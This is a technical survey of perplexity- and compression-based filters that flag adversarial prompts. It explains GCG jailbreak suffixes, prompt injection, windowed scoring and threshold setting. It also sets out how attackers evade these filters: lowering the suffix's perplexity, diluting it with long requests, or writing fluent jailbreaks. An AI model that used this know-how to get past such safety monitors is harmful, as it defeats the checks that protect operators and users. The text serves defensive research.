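# Perplexity and compression signals as defenses against adversarial prompts and inputs

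## What the signals measure and which attacks they were meant to catch

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Researchers mostly use it to compare language models, but since 2023 some have also used it for security. A program computes an input's perplexity before a chatbot processes it and flags the input if the score is too high. File compression provides much the same measurement, because predictable text compresses to a smaller size. An information-content filter is any detector that judges a text by its perplexity, entropy (average unpredictability) or compressibility rather than by its meaning.

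The first such filters for chatbots were a response to one attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a computer search for strings that make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. The strings looked like gibberish. The paper came out in July, and by the end of September two other groups had tested whether perplexity could catch the strings.

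### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", to take an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, the word "blue" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole text of N tokens:

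$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability a model gives a text depends heavily on word order. A model gives the sentence "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" a far higher probability than the same words shuffled. None of the words is rare, but shuffling makes them improbable because each one then follows words that it does not normally follow.

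The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$s_i=-\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 1/1,000 has 6.9. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\right)$$

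Averaging over tokens is necessary because a text's probability shrinks with each added token. Without averaging, a long, ordinary letter would look more suspicious than a short string of nonsense.

A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if each token had been one of 50 equally likely choices. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text in the language. Another model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On "red red red red blue", its surprisals are 0.22 four times and 2.30 once, an average of 0.64, so its perplexity is about 1.9. On "blue green blue green blue", every surprisal is 2.30, so its perplexity is 10.

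That last comparison holds the model fixed and changes the text, whereas perplexity is usually used to compare models on the same text. For example, Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and ran each on the same 1.5 million words of test text. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Lower is better. A filter uses one model, which need not be the model it protects, to score each incoming text.

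Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Text models trained on Shakespeare are almost useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*, though both are English, so a high score may only mean that a text is unlike the scoring model's training data. Conversely, a text that was in the training data scores artificially low. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* points out that the way a model cuts text into tokens also affects the score. Many filters use GPT-2, a small and old model. Its large version gives Wikipedia text a perplexity between 16 and 19, depending on how much context it has for each prediction. A filter can compute perplexity over the whole input or over short stretches of it.

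### Why a predictor is also a compressor

With logarithms in base 2, surprisal comes out in bits, and the bits have a concrete meaning. They are the space that a well-designed code needs to store the token. Rare tokens get long codes and common tokens get short ones. Summed over a text, the surprisals give its code length:

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity and bits per token are the same quantity on two scales. A perplexity of 100 is log₂ 100, or 6.64, bits per token. Twenty tokens take about 81 bits at a perplexity of 16.44, the better of GPT-2's two scores on Wikipedia, and about 199 bits at a perplexity of 1,000.

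Arithmetic coding comes closest to this ideal length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes it as repeatedly narrowing an interval. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. The compressed file is a binary number that falls inside the final interval. In the three-word language, the model that favors red ends "red red red red blue" with an interval 0.041 wide, which takes about 4.6 bits to identify. For "blue green blue green blue", the interval is 0.00001 wide and takes 16.6 bits. Rounding to whole bits adds at most two. A decoder with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly.

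How well this works depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are, a point that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes about language models in particular. Delétang and colleagues measured the effect on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The standard compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3% of its original size, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to 8.9%, and Chinchilla (70 billion) to 8.3%. Those figures exclude the size of the model. With Chinchilla's parameters included, the compressed file is 140 times larger than the original. That matters for saving disk space but not for filtering prompts, because a filter's operator does not ship the model with each prompt. Prediction can still beat gzip by a wide margin when the program's size is included. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) gives 323 megabytes for gzip and 97 for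 the best neural entry on the same kind of test, as of September 2026.

No lossless compressor can shorten every input, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Delétang and colleagues included random data as a check, and neither gzip nor the large language models made it smaller; Llama 2 made it 3% larger. A compressor that works well on ordinary prose does so by giving longer encodings to strings that hardly anyone writes, and a filter needs this contrast. A compressor such as gzip can also stand in for the scoring model, because the extra bytes it needs when a token is added to a text imply a probability for that token.

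### Jailbreaks, injections and optimized suffixes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is the user who enters it. Early jailbreaks were written by hand. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) describes the typical form as a hypothetical scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions.

In indirect prompt injection, a term Greshake and colleagues introduced in the same paper, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document or e-mail that the model will read while working for an innocent user. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as text. A jailbreak usually yields forbidden content, whereas an injection can harm a particular person, for instance by making an assistant forward private files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini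 and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attack defeats the wishes of the model's designer, as in a jailbreak, or those of the user, as in an injection.

Neither definition mentions strange-looking text. That came from the adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. Zou and colleagues called their search greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It begins with a placeholder suffix and changes it a token at a time over hundreds of steps, using the model's gradients (estimates of how each change would affect the result) to choose which substitutions to try. What it minimizes is

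$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{affirmative opening}\mid\text{request}+\text{suffix})$$

The affirmative opening is a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The researchers targeted only the opening because a model that starts by agreeing tends to complete the rest of the answer.

This loss is the surprisal of the first few words of the model's reply, and it does not include the surprisal of the suffix. The search could use any token in the vocabulary at any position, and the objective did not reward readability. Judging by GPT-2's score on Wikipedia, ordinary prose offers the equivalent of about sixteen choices per token, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Readable strings are a tiny share of the strings the search could reach, so it was very unlikely to find one. Still, Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes contained fragments that read like garbled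 instructions to do what the objective rewarded.

Most earlier attacks on text systems aimed to fool classifiers, such as a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Such an attack revealed a meaningful failure only if the altered review kept its original meaning, since misclassifying junk matters little. Researchers therefore limited themselves to small changes, such as synonyms, that kept the text readable. Attacks on chatbots don't have this constraint, because a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions has failed whatever the prompt looked like.

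When the search built a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful behaviors, it got Vicuna-7B, an open model, to produce 99 of them. Suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a success if any of several suffixes worked. All of these models are long obsolete, and the percentages don't show how well the attack works on current ones. The lasting result was showing that jailbreaks could be produced automatically.

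### The high-perplexity tail

Proposals to filter prompts by perplexity followed almost immediately. In August 2023, Alon and Kamfonas used the published GCG code to generate 1,407 prompts and scored them with GPT-2 (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*). Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for some prompts in which the search had left its placeholder, a row of one repeated symbol, unchanged. Those scored below 18 because perplexity measures how predictable text is, not whether it makes sense. In September, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set a threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*). Across the five models they tested, at most 1% of prompts with a GCG suffix scored below it.

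Both filters rest on the hypothesis that normal chatbot inputs have low perplexity and attacks have high perplexity, so a threshold can separate them. Either part of the hypothesis can be false on its own. The filter misses attacks that are probable text and raises false alarms on harmless inputs that are improbable. Alon and Kamfonas already had examples of both errors, in handwritten jailbreaks that scored like normal text and ordinary prompts that scored ten times higher than the attacks.

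The two claims also differ in who controls whether they hold. The predictability of harmless inputs depends on a system's users, and an operator can measure it but not change it. Attackers decide whether their attacks are improbable. GCG's suffixes had high perplexity because its designers had no reason to prevent it, and Jain and colleagues say that the filter relies on this property "when it is present".

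### Measuring success, and against whom

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags. Jain and colleagues reported a rate of about one in ten for their filters on a set of ordinary instructions, and judged that too high for a system that discards whatever it flags.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack has to pass the filter and then work on the model behind it, so this rate differs from the share of attacks that the filter misses. On ChatGLM-6B, one of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested, the adversarial suffixes succeeded only 4% of the time with no filter, so catching 99% of them, though a good detection result, prevents very little harm. Definitions of success also vary, so rates from different papers are often not comparable. Zou and colleagues, for example, required the exact target text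 in one experiment and a reasonable attempt at the harmful task in another.

Both rates depend on the attacker. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to pass it. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had mostly reused old prompts or run generic searches not tailored to the defense.

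Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker a defense must withstand. Jain and colleagues limited the attacker to the computation used by the original GCG attack, 513,000 model evaluations. They considered robustness against someone who knows every part of the system only an aspiration, since a company can keep its detection model secret. Nasr and colleagues follow the older convention of computer security, in which the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day was never secure. The stricter standard seems better for perplexity filters because so little about them can be kept secret. The formula is in textbooks, and suitable scoring models are free to download. An attacker who suspects such a filter can add perplexity to the quantity the search minimizes, or skip the search and write the attack in plain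 English.

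## Computing a perplexity score for a prompt

Anyone building a perplexity filter has to choose which model supplies the token probabilities, whether to place other text before the prompt, and how to combine the surprisals, one per token, into a single score. Depending on these choices, two filters can score the same prompt very differently, and one may catch an attack that the other misses.

### The scoring model

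The protected model can score its own input, as in the filters Jain and colleagues set up. This adds little computation because the model already computes token probabilities as it reads. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a well-built filter of this kind might add no computation to normal serving. The operator needs access to the probabilities, so the method is available to a company that runs its own model but not to a customer whose interface returns only text.

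The alternative is a separate scoring model, usually a small one such as GPT-2. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding checks to chatbots, uses GPT-2 Large. The library's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection* reports an average delay of 115 milliseconds on a GPU for prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. On a CPU the average is about two seconds, which would bother most users if it came before every reply.

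Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, tested open models to compare filters that use the target model to score its own input with filters that use a separate model. They scored each prompt by its most surprising ten-token stretch and set each threshold to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. Without a filter, GCG succeeded against Qwen-7B 79% of the time. When Qwen-7B scored its own input, 18% of attempts still got past the filter and worked. When a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B did the scoring, none did. On Gemma-7B, self-scoring stopped none of the successful GCG attacks, while the separate model stopped all of them. The thresholds were equally strict, so the difference came from how well each model's surprisals separated attacks from ordinary text. Mura and colleagues chose their separate model after seeing that some models suited the job better than others, so an arbitrary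 substitute may not do as well.

### What comes before the prompt

The first token of a prompt has nothing before it, so a model can predict it only from how texts tend to begin. Common code, including Hugging Face's example, leaves this token out and averages the other N − 1 surprisals. A prompt of one token then has no surprisals to average. Alon and Kamfonas found that "yes", "thanks" and "continue", replies taken from real conversations, had no perplexity score for this reason. A filter needs a rule for such inputs, and letting them through is reasonable because one token leaves no room for an adversarial suffix.

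The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, which makes the scores of short texts erratic. In *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), well-written Wikipedia sentences under 25 tokens had a very wide range of perplexities, and perplexity fell as sentences got longer, although their quality did not change. One remedy, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes for a related problem, is to compare each text only with others of the same length.

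Another option is to put text before the prompt when scoring it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, put each user message after a fixed system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and averaged over the user's tokens only. This gives the first word of the message a context, so even a one-word message such as "yes" gets a score. The operator has to use the same context when setting the threshold, because extra context generally lowers perplexity.

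GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a program has to split longer prompts into blocks. If the blocks don't overlap, the tokens at the start of each one lose their earlier context and their scores come out too high. Hugging Face recommends overlapping the blocks. In its example, each block starts 512 tokens after the previous one, and the program counts only the tokens it has not yet scored, so every token counted in later blocks has at least 512 tokens of context. The overlap lowers GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.44 to 16.44.

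### Whole prompts, windows and dilution

The simplest score is the perplexity of the whole prompt. Its weakness is that ordinary text dilutes a suspicious part. Suppose that a request has n tokens with an average surprisal of r nats, and that a suffix has m tokens with an average of s. Then

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}=\frac{n\,r+m\,s}{n+m}$$

Suppose a prompt has a 40-token request at 3 nats per token and a 20-token adversarial suffix at 8. The total is 120 + 160 = 280 nats over 60 tokens, or 4.67 per token, and the perplexity is 106. The request alone would score 20, so a threshold of 50 catches the attack. With a 400-token request and the same suffix, the total is 1,360 nats over 420 tokens, or 3.24 per token. The perplexity is then about 25, and the prompt passes. Including a long system prompt in the average dilutes the suffix in the same way.

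Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches and keeping the highest score. With a window of W tokens, the version that Mura and colleagues used is

$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x)=\max_{t}\;\exp\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t}^{t+W-1}s_i\right)$$

A window that covers only suffix tokens has a perplexity of e⁸, or about 2,981, however long the request is. The scoring model can still process the entire prompt, because the window only limits which surprisals go into each average.

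Windows can be separate chunks or can slide one token at a time. Jain and colleagues used chunks of ten tokens. A ten-token suffix may be split evenly between two chunks, and with the surprisals above, each chunk would average 5.5 nats, a perplexity of only 245. A ten-token sliding window always covers the whole suffix at some position. Sliding adds very little computation, since the model computes the surprisals once and the rest is averaging.

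Dilution occurred in one of Mura and colleagues' attacks, which puts a fixed template of about 500 tokens before an optimized suffix of about 25. The table gives the attack's success rate, in percent, against five of the models they tested, with each filter again set to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts.

| Protected model | No filter | Whole prompt, self-scored | 10-token window, self-scored | 10-token window, separate scoring model |
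|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.1 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.2 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 81.8 | 81.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.9 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 3.1 |

Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt stopped no attacks. Computing it over a window fixed this on two models, but on the other three the window worked well only when a separate model did the scoring.

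A prompt's average perplexity tends to fall as the prompt gets longer, but the maximum over its windows can only rise, because each added window is another chance for a high score. A long, harmless message containing one web address or formula may have an unremarkable average and a very high maximum. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold than a whole-prompt filter to avoid flagging such messages.

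The best window length depends on the scoring model and the attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six open models. They used 1,012 attacks from five methods and an equal number of harmless questions, chosen so that the whole-prompt perplexities of the two groups matched. With whole-prompt scoring, a randomly chosen attack therefore scored above a randomly chosen harmless prompt about half the time, no better than chance. With the best window for each model, it did so 77% to 91% of the time. By a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, the best length was 1 token on two models, 10 on three and 15 on one. Twenty was the worst on all six, because a window that long usually mixes the suffix with ordinary text. Jain and colleagues tested suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and found that a 10-token window did best on average. Ten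 seems a sensible default for an operator who does not know what suffix length to expect.

### Adding prompt length

In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas kept the whole-prompt score and added a second feature, the number of tokens in the prompt.

Prompt length helps distinguish attacks from harmless prompts that also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found that many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity in their data were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, often with foreign words, code, mathematics, misspellings or odd symbols. A GCG attack has to be longer, because it consists of a complete request followed by a suffix of about twenty tokens. A perplexity of 1,500 is therefore much stronger evidence of an attack in a sixty-token prompt than in a four-token one, but a threshold on perplexity alone would treat the two prompts the same.

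Their attacks were the 1,407 GCG prompts and 79 handwritten jailbreaks from a public collection. For harmless prompts they combined seven sources, with about 175,000 prompts in total. By far the largest was Tapir, a collection of 116,862 training instructions. The others included 6,994 human messages to GPT-4, 11,873 reading-comprehension questions with their passages, and 10,000 programming instructions. Attacks made up less than 1% of all the prompts. They trained the classifier on half of the attacks and 70% of the harmless prompts, and divided the rest equally between tuning and testing.

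The classifier was LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the perplexity is above one value and the length above another, so together the trees can mark out an irregular region of the plane in which the attacks lie. Alon and Kamfonas judged the result by the F2 score:

$$F_2=\frac{5\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{4\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

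Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and F2 gives it more weight than precision. The scores on the test set, in percent, were:

| Filter | All attacks | Without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| Perplexity and length (LightGBM) | 94.2 | 99.1 |

The best threshold on perplexity alone was 997, so the second row shows roughly the best the simple filter could do. The classifier, which also uses prompt length, caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

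The 99.1% figure probably overstates how much length helps in general. Two thirds of the harmless prompts came from one collection, and all the machine-made attacks came from one program with its default settings, which made them similar in length. The classifier learned the lengths and perplexities typical of those prompts. By the dilution formula, a longer request makes an attack longer and lowers its perplexity, which brings it closer to the range where harmless prompts are common.

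NVIDIA's library combines the two quantities differently. One of its two checks divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is high. This targets handwritten jailbreaks, which tend to be long, fluent scenarios. The median ratio was 47 for the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and 2.4 for other prompts, but at the default threshold of 89.79 the check catches only 31% of the jailbreaks. GCG prompts score near zero on this check because their perplexity is high. The second check is meant to catch them by computing the perplexity of the beginning and the end of an input separately, for inputs of more than twenty words. It works like a windowed filter with two fixed positions, so it could miss a strange string in the middle of a long prompt. NVIDIA reports that this check catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts, but it set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those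 same 50 prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the check works on new attacks.

Some features need no scoring model. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer gives a string its own token only if the string was common in the data used to build the tokenizer. Encoded or enciphered text therefore breaks into many short tokens, and a low average can reveal it. Another option that takes little compute is to replace the neural scoring model with an n-gram model, a lookup table of how often short sequences of tokens occur.

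### Labeling individual tokens

A windowed filter locates a suspicious string only roughly. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023), a workshop paper, instead presents a method that labels each token as part of an attack or not. High surprisal alone is not enough to identify attack tokens, because ordinary text contains rare words and an adversarial suffix contains some predictable tokens. The method therefore favors giving adjacent tokens the same label.

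It compares two explanations of each token. Either the token is ordinary text, and the scoring model gives its probability, or it is adversarial, and every printable token was equally likely. The second assumption is a deliberate simplification of how a search such as GCG chooses tokens. Let cᵢ be 0 for an ordinary token and 1 for an adversarial one, and let V be the number of printable tokens. The first algorithm looks for the labels that minimize

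$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-c_i)\,s_i+c_i(\ln V+\mu)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|$$

The filter chooses the labels that minimize a total penalty. Labeling a token ordinary adds the token's surprisal to the total, and labeling it adversarial adds ln V + µ, where µ adjusts how readily the filter flags tokens. Each switch between labels adds λ. With λ at zero, the filter labels each token independently, while an extremely large λ makes it give the whole prompt one label, which is close to whole-prompt scoring.

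By default, Hu and colleagues set λ to 20 and µ to −1. If V is 50,000, ln V is 10.8, so an adversarial label costs 9.8. The effect of the settings shows in a few cases:

- A 20-token suffix at 12 nats per token costs 240 as ordinary text. As an attack it costs 196, plus 20 for the single switch where it begins, so the filter flags it.
- A rare surname at 18 nats in the middle of a sentence costs 18 as an ordinary token. Flagging it would cost 9.8 plus 40 for two switches, so the filter leaves it alone.
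- Three ordinary words at 3 nats each inside the suffix would be 20.4 cheaper as ordinary text, but two more switches would cost 40. They stay flagged.
- The suffix at 8 nats per token from the dilution example costs 160 as ordinary text and 216 as an attack. These settings miss it.

A 60-token prompt has about 10¹⁸ possible labelings, too many to try one by one. The algorithm finds the best one in two passes:

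1. It gets the surprisal of every token from the scoring model. For the first token it makes the two explanations equally probable, because a token without context would otherwise often cause a false alarm.
2. It goes through the prompt from left to right and keeps two running totals. One is the lowest cost of any labeling so far that ends with an ordinary label, and the other is the lowest that ends with an adversarial label. To extend either total by a token, it takes the cheaper of staying with the same label and switching, and adds the new token's cost.
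3. At the last token it picks the label with the lower total.
4. It then goes back from right to left and picks, for each token, the label that led to the total it chose.

The second algorithm gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. It treats each labeling as having a probability proportional to e⁻ᶜ, where C is the total that the first algorithm minimizes, so labelings with lower totals are more likely. The left-to-right pass adds up the probabilities of all labelings that end in a given label, where the first algorithm kept only the best one. At the last token, the two sums give the probability that this token is adversarial. The right-to-left pass then calculates each earlier token's probability from the stored sums and the probability of the token after it. Finally, the algorithm computes the probability that every token in the prompt is ordinary. In one of the paper's examples,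 this is 0.99997 for a plainly worded request and about 10⁻²⁷ for the same request with a GCG suffix. These extreme values follow from the assumption about how attacks are generated and are not estimates of a filter's error rates.

Hu and colleagues tested both algorithms on 107 GCG suffixes attached to requests and on requests without a suffix. Both correctly identified which prompts had a suffix. With the default settings and the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), about 90% of the tokens they flagged belonged to a suffix, and they flagged 98% of all suffix tokens. That model needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor. Larger models, up to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, classified the prompts equally well and marked the start and end of the suffix more precisely.

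The perfect score comes from an easy test, in which all the attacks came from one method and the harmless prompts were plainly worded English requests, with no code, foreign languages or one-word replies. The more useful result is the location of the suffix, which whole-prompt scoring can't provide. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on attacks being both improbable and contiguous. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead use change detection to find where the model's uncertainty shifts within a prompt, an approach meant for more fluent suffixes.

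### Why thresholds do not carry over

Each of these scores is an average or a sum over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, with a total surprisal of 120 nats. If the first model's tokenizer splits the sentence into 40 tokens, its perplexity is about 20. If the second's splits it into 30, its perplexity is about 55. A threshold of 50 would flag the sentence only under the second model, even though both predict it equally well.

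Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes much of this effect. *zip2zip* (2025) gives the formula for a text of B bytes:

$$\text{Byte-PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\right)$$

In the example above, both models would get the same value. However, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, which affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits per token. Even untrained models get different values if their tokenizers differ.

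A prompt's language affects its perplexity through both the tokenizer and the model. A tokenizer built mostly on English cuts other languages into more pieces, which can lower perplexity because the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess. But a model that has seen little of the language raises it. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) calls direct comparison of perplexity scores across languages meaningless. NVIDIA warns that its checks are for English only and will raise many more false alarms on other languages and on code. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a detector of machine-written text that also relies on perplexity, did worse on multilingual text in particular when its developers replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2, whose training data was smaller and more heavily English. Its false positive rate rose by six percentage points.

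Larger models usually predict text better, so their scores are lower. On a multilingual web collection, *zip2zip* reports byte-level perplexities of 1.88 for a Phi model with 4 billion parameters and 1.82 for one with 14 billion. At four bytes per token, these correspond to per-token perplexities of about 12.5 and 11. Hu and colleagues had to search for new settings for each model they tried. The best λ ranged from 6 to 20 and the best µ from −2 to 0.5, with no steady trend by model size.

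Rescaling can make scores from different models comparable. *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for spotting invented facts by comparing several models, rescales each model's scores so that those for the words of the user's question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It leaves up to five opening tokens out of that calculation because they often score unusually high. A filter could rescale its scores in the same way, using a sample of harmless prompts instead of the question. But rescaling does not fix a weak scoring model. When Mura and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model to give the same false positive rate, Gemma-7B still missed the attacks that another model caught.

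If the protected model scores its own input, the operator has to set a new threshold and retest the filter each time that model is replaced. An operator who uses a separate scoring model can keep the same version for years and has to recalibrate only when the users' prompts change.

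## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

To use perplexity as a filter, an operator picks a threshold and treats every prompt that scores above it as a possible attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. A suffix made without regard to the filter usually scores so far above ordinary text that almost any sensible threshold catches it. The choice of threshold has much more effect on the number of false alarms than on how many of these suffixes are caught. Where attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

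### Choosing a threshold

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests in plain English. For the windowed filter, they used the highest score of any ten-token chunk in the collection. As a result, neither filter can flag a plain AdvBench request, which makes sense if the chatbot itself refuses such requests and the filter only has to detect added suffixes. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applied the same rule to its own data, using the lowest threshold that flagged none of the original prompts.

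Setting the threshold at the highest score among the reference prompts is simple, but it lets a single prompt decide the threshold. One prompt with a rare name or a typing error can raise it considerably. If new prompts come from the same source as the n reference prompts, the chance that the next one exceeds the threshold is 1/(n + 1), or 0.2% for 500 reference prompts. The rule doesn't guarantee this rate for prompts unlike those in the reference set.

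Other researchers fix the false positive rate instead. They score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that a chosen share exceed it. Mura and colleagues allowed false alarms on 0.5% of 600 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, allowed them on 1% or 5% of 735 real user prompts from a collection called OASST1. For *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind calibrated the threshold on harmless e-mails because the filter screened e-mails that an assistant retrieves.

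Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a large sample of harmless prompts. A threshold that flags 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts flags only three, so the rate on new prompts from the same sources could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. Estimating the rate to within about 20% of its true value takes roughly 100 flagged prompts, which at a rate of 0.5% means scoring about 20,000 harmless prompts.

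An operator with enough traffic can skip the labeling and set the threshold at a fixed percentile, such as one that flags the top 0.5% of last week's prompts. This determines the total number of alarms but not how many are false. On 100,000 prompts, it raises 500 alarms. If 100 prompts are attacks and all score at the top, the other 400 alarms are false. If attackers send 1,000 strings of gibberish and the operator recomputes the percentile on that day's traffic, the filter still flags only 500 prompts and misses at least half of the attacks. It is safer to compute the threshold from a period whose highest-scoring prompts someone has read, and to keep it until the traffic changes.

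The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) focuses on rates of 1% or less, on the grounds that deployed systems have to keep false positives very low. If the filter checks every message and false alarms are independent, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at a 1% rate, and a 73% chance at 6.29%, the average rate Jain and colleagues measured for their plain filter. Real false alarms are probably less evenly spread, since someone who often pastes code will set off the filter repeatedly, while someone who writes ordinary English may never do so. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, found that guardrails that consider the whole conversation tend to raise fewer false alarms than those that judge single messages or tokens.

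### Detection of suffixes that ignore the filter

At most 1% of GCG suffixes passed Jain and colleagues' plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. The five models they used date from 2023, but later tests with newer models and stricter thresholds gave much the same result.

One of these tests comes from *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing detector called SALO. SALO is a small neural network that checks a model's internal activations for signs that the model has recognized a harmful request. Hu, Wang and colleagues compared it with several older defenses, including the perplexity filter. They set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a collection made up mostly of harmless questions that sound harmful.

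| Test | Threshold set on | Harmless prompts flagged | Result for machine-made strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | Highest AdvBench score | 6.3% of AlpacaEval | 0 to 1% passed |
| Jain and colleagues, 10-token chunks | Highest AdvBench chunk | 8.9% of AlpacaEval | 0% passed |
| Mura and colleagues, 10-token sliding window | 600 harmless prompts | 0.5% | No GCG attack passed and then worked |
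| Al-Lawati and colleagues, perplexity per character | 735 user prompts | 1.1% | None of 805 passed |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues, perplexity filter | XSTest | 10% | No GCG attack passed |

Mura and colleagues' test was the broadest, with 13 models. Without a filter, GCG succeeded in up to 90% of attempts, depending on the model. With a filter that used the separate, safety-trained scoring model, GCG's success rate fell to zero on all 13. The success rate of GBDA, another gradient-based search for suffixes, fell to zero on 12. On the other, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell only from 8.2% to 7.6%, but plain requests with no suffix succeeded 6.3% of the time, so GBDA's suffixes had added little to the success rate even without the filter.

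The threshold hardly affects these results because the gap between the two kinds of text is wide. In one of Mura and colleagues' examples, a short request for misinformation about smoking has a maximum window perplexity of 85. Adding a GCG suffix raises it to about 324,000. Any threshold between those values separates the two prompts.

GCG suffixes are so improbable that the whole-prompt average was usually enough to detect them when each model scored its own input. At the same 0.5% false positive rate, GCG's success rate fell to 0.6% or less on 12 of the 13 models and to 12% on Qwen-7B. However, the test favored the filter because the harmful requests averaged only 15 to 20 tokens. The suffix therefore made up about half of each prompt, leaving little ordinary text to dilute its effect on the average.

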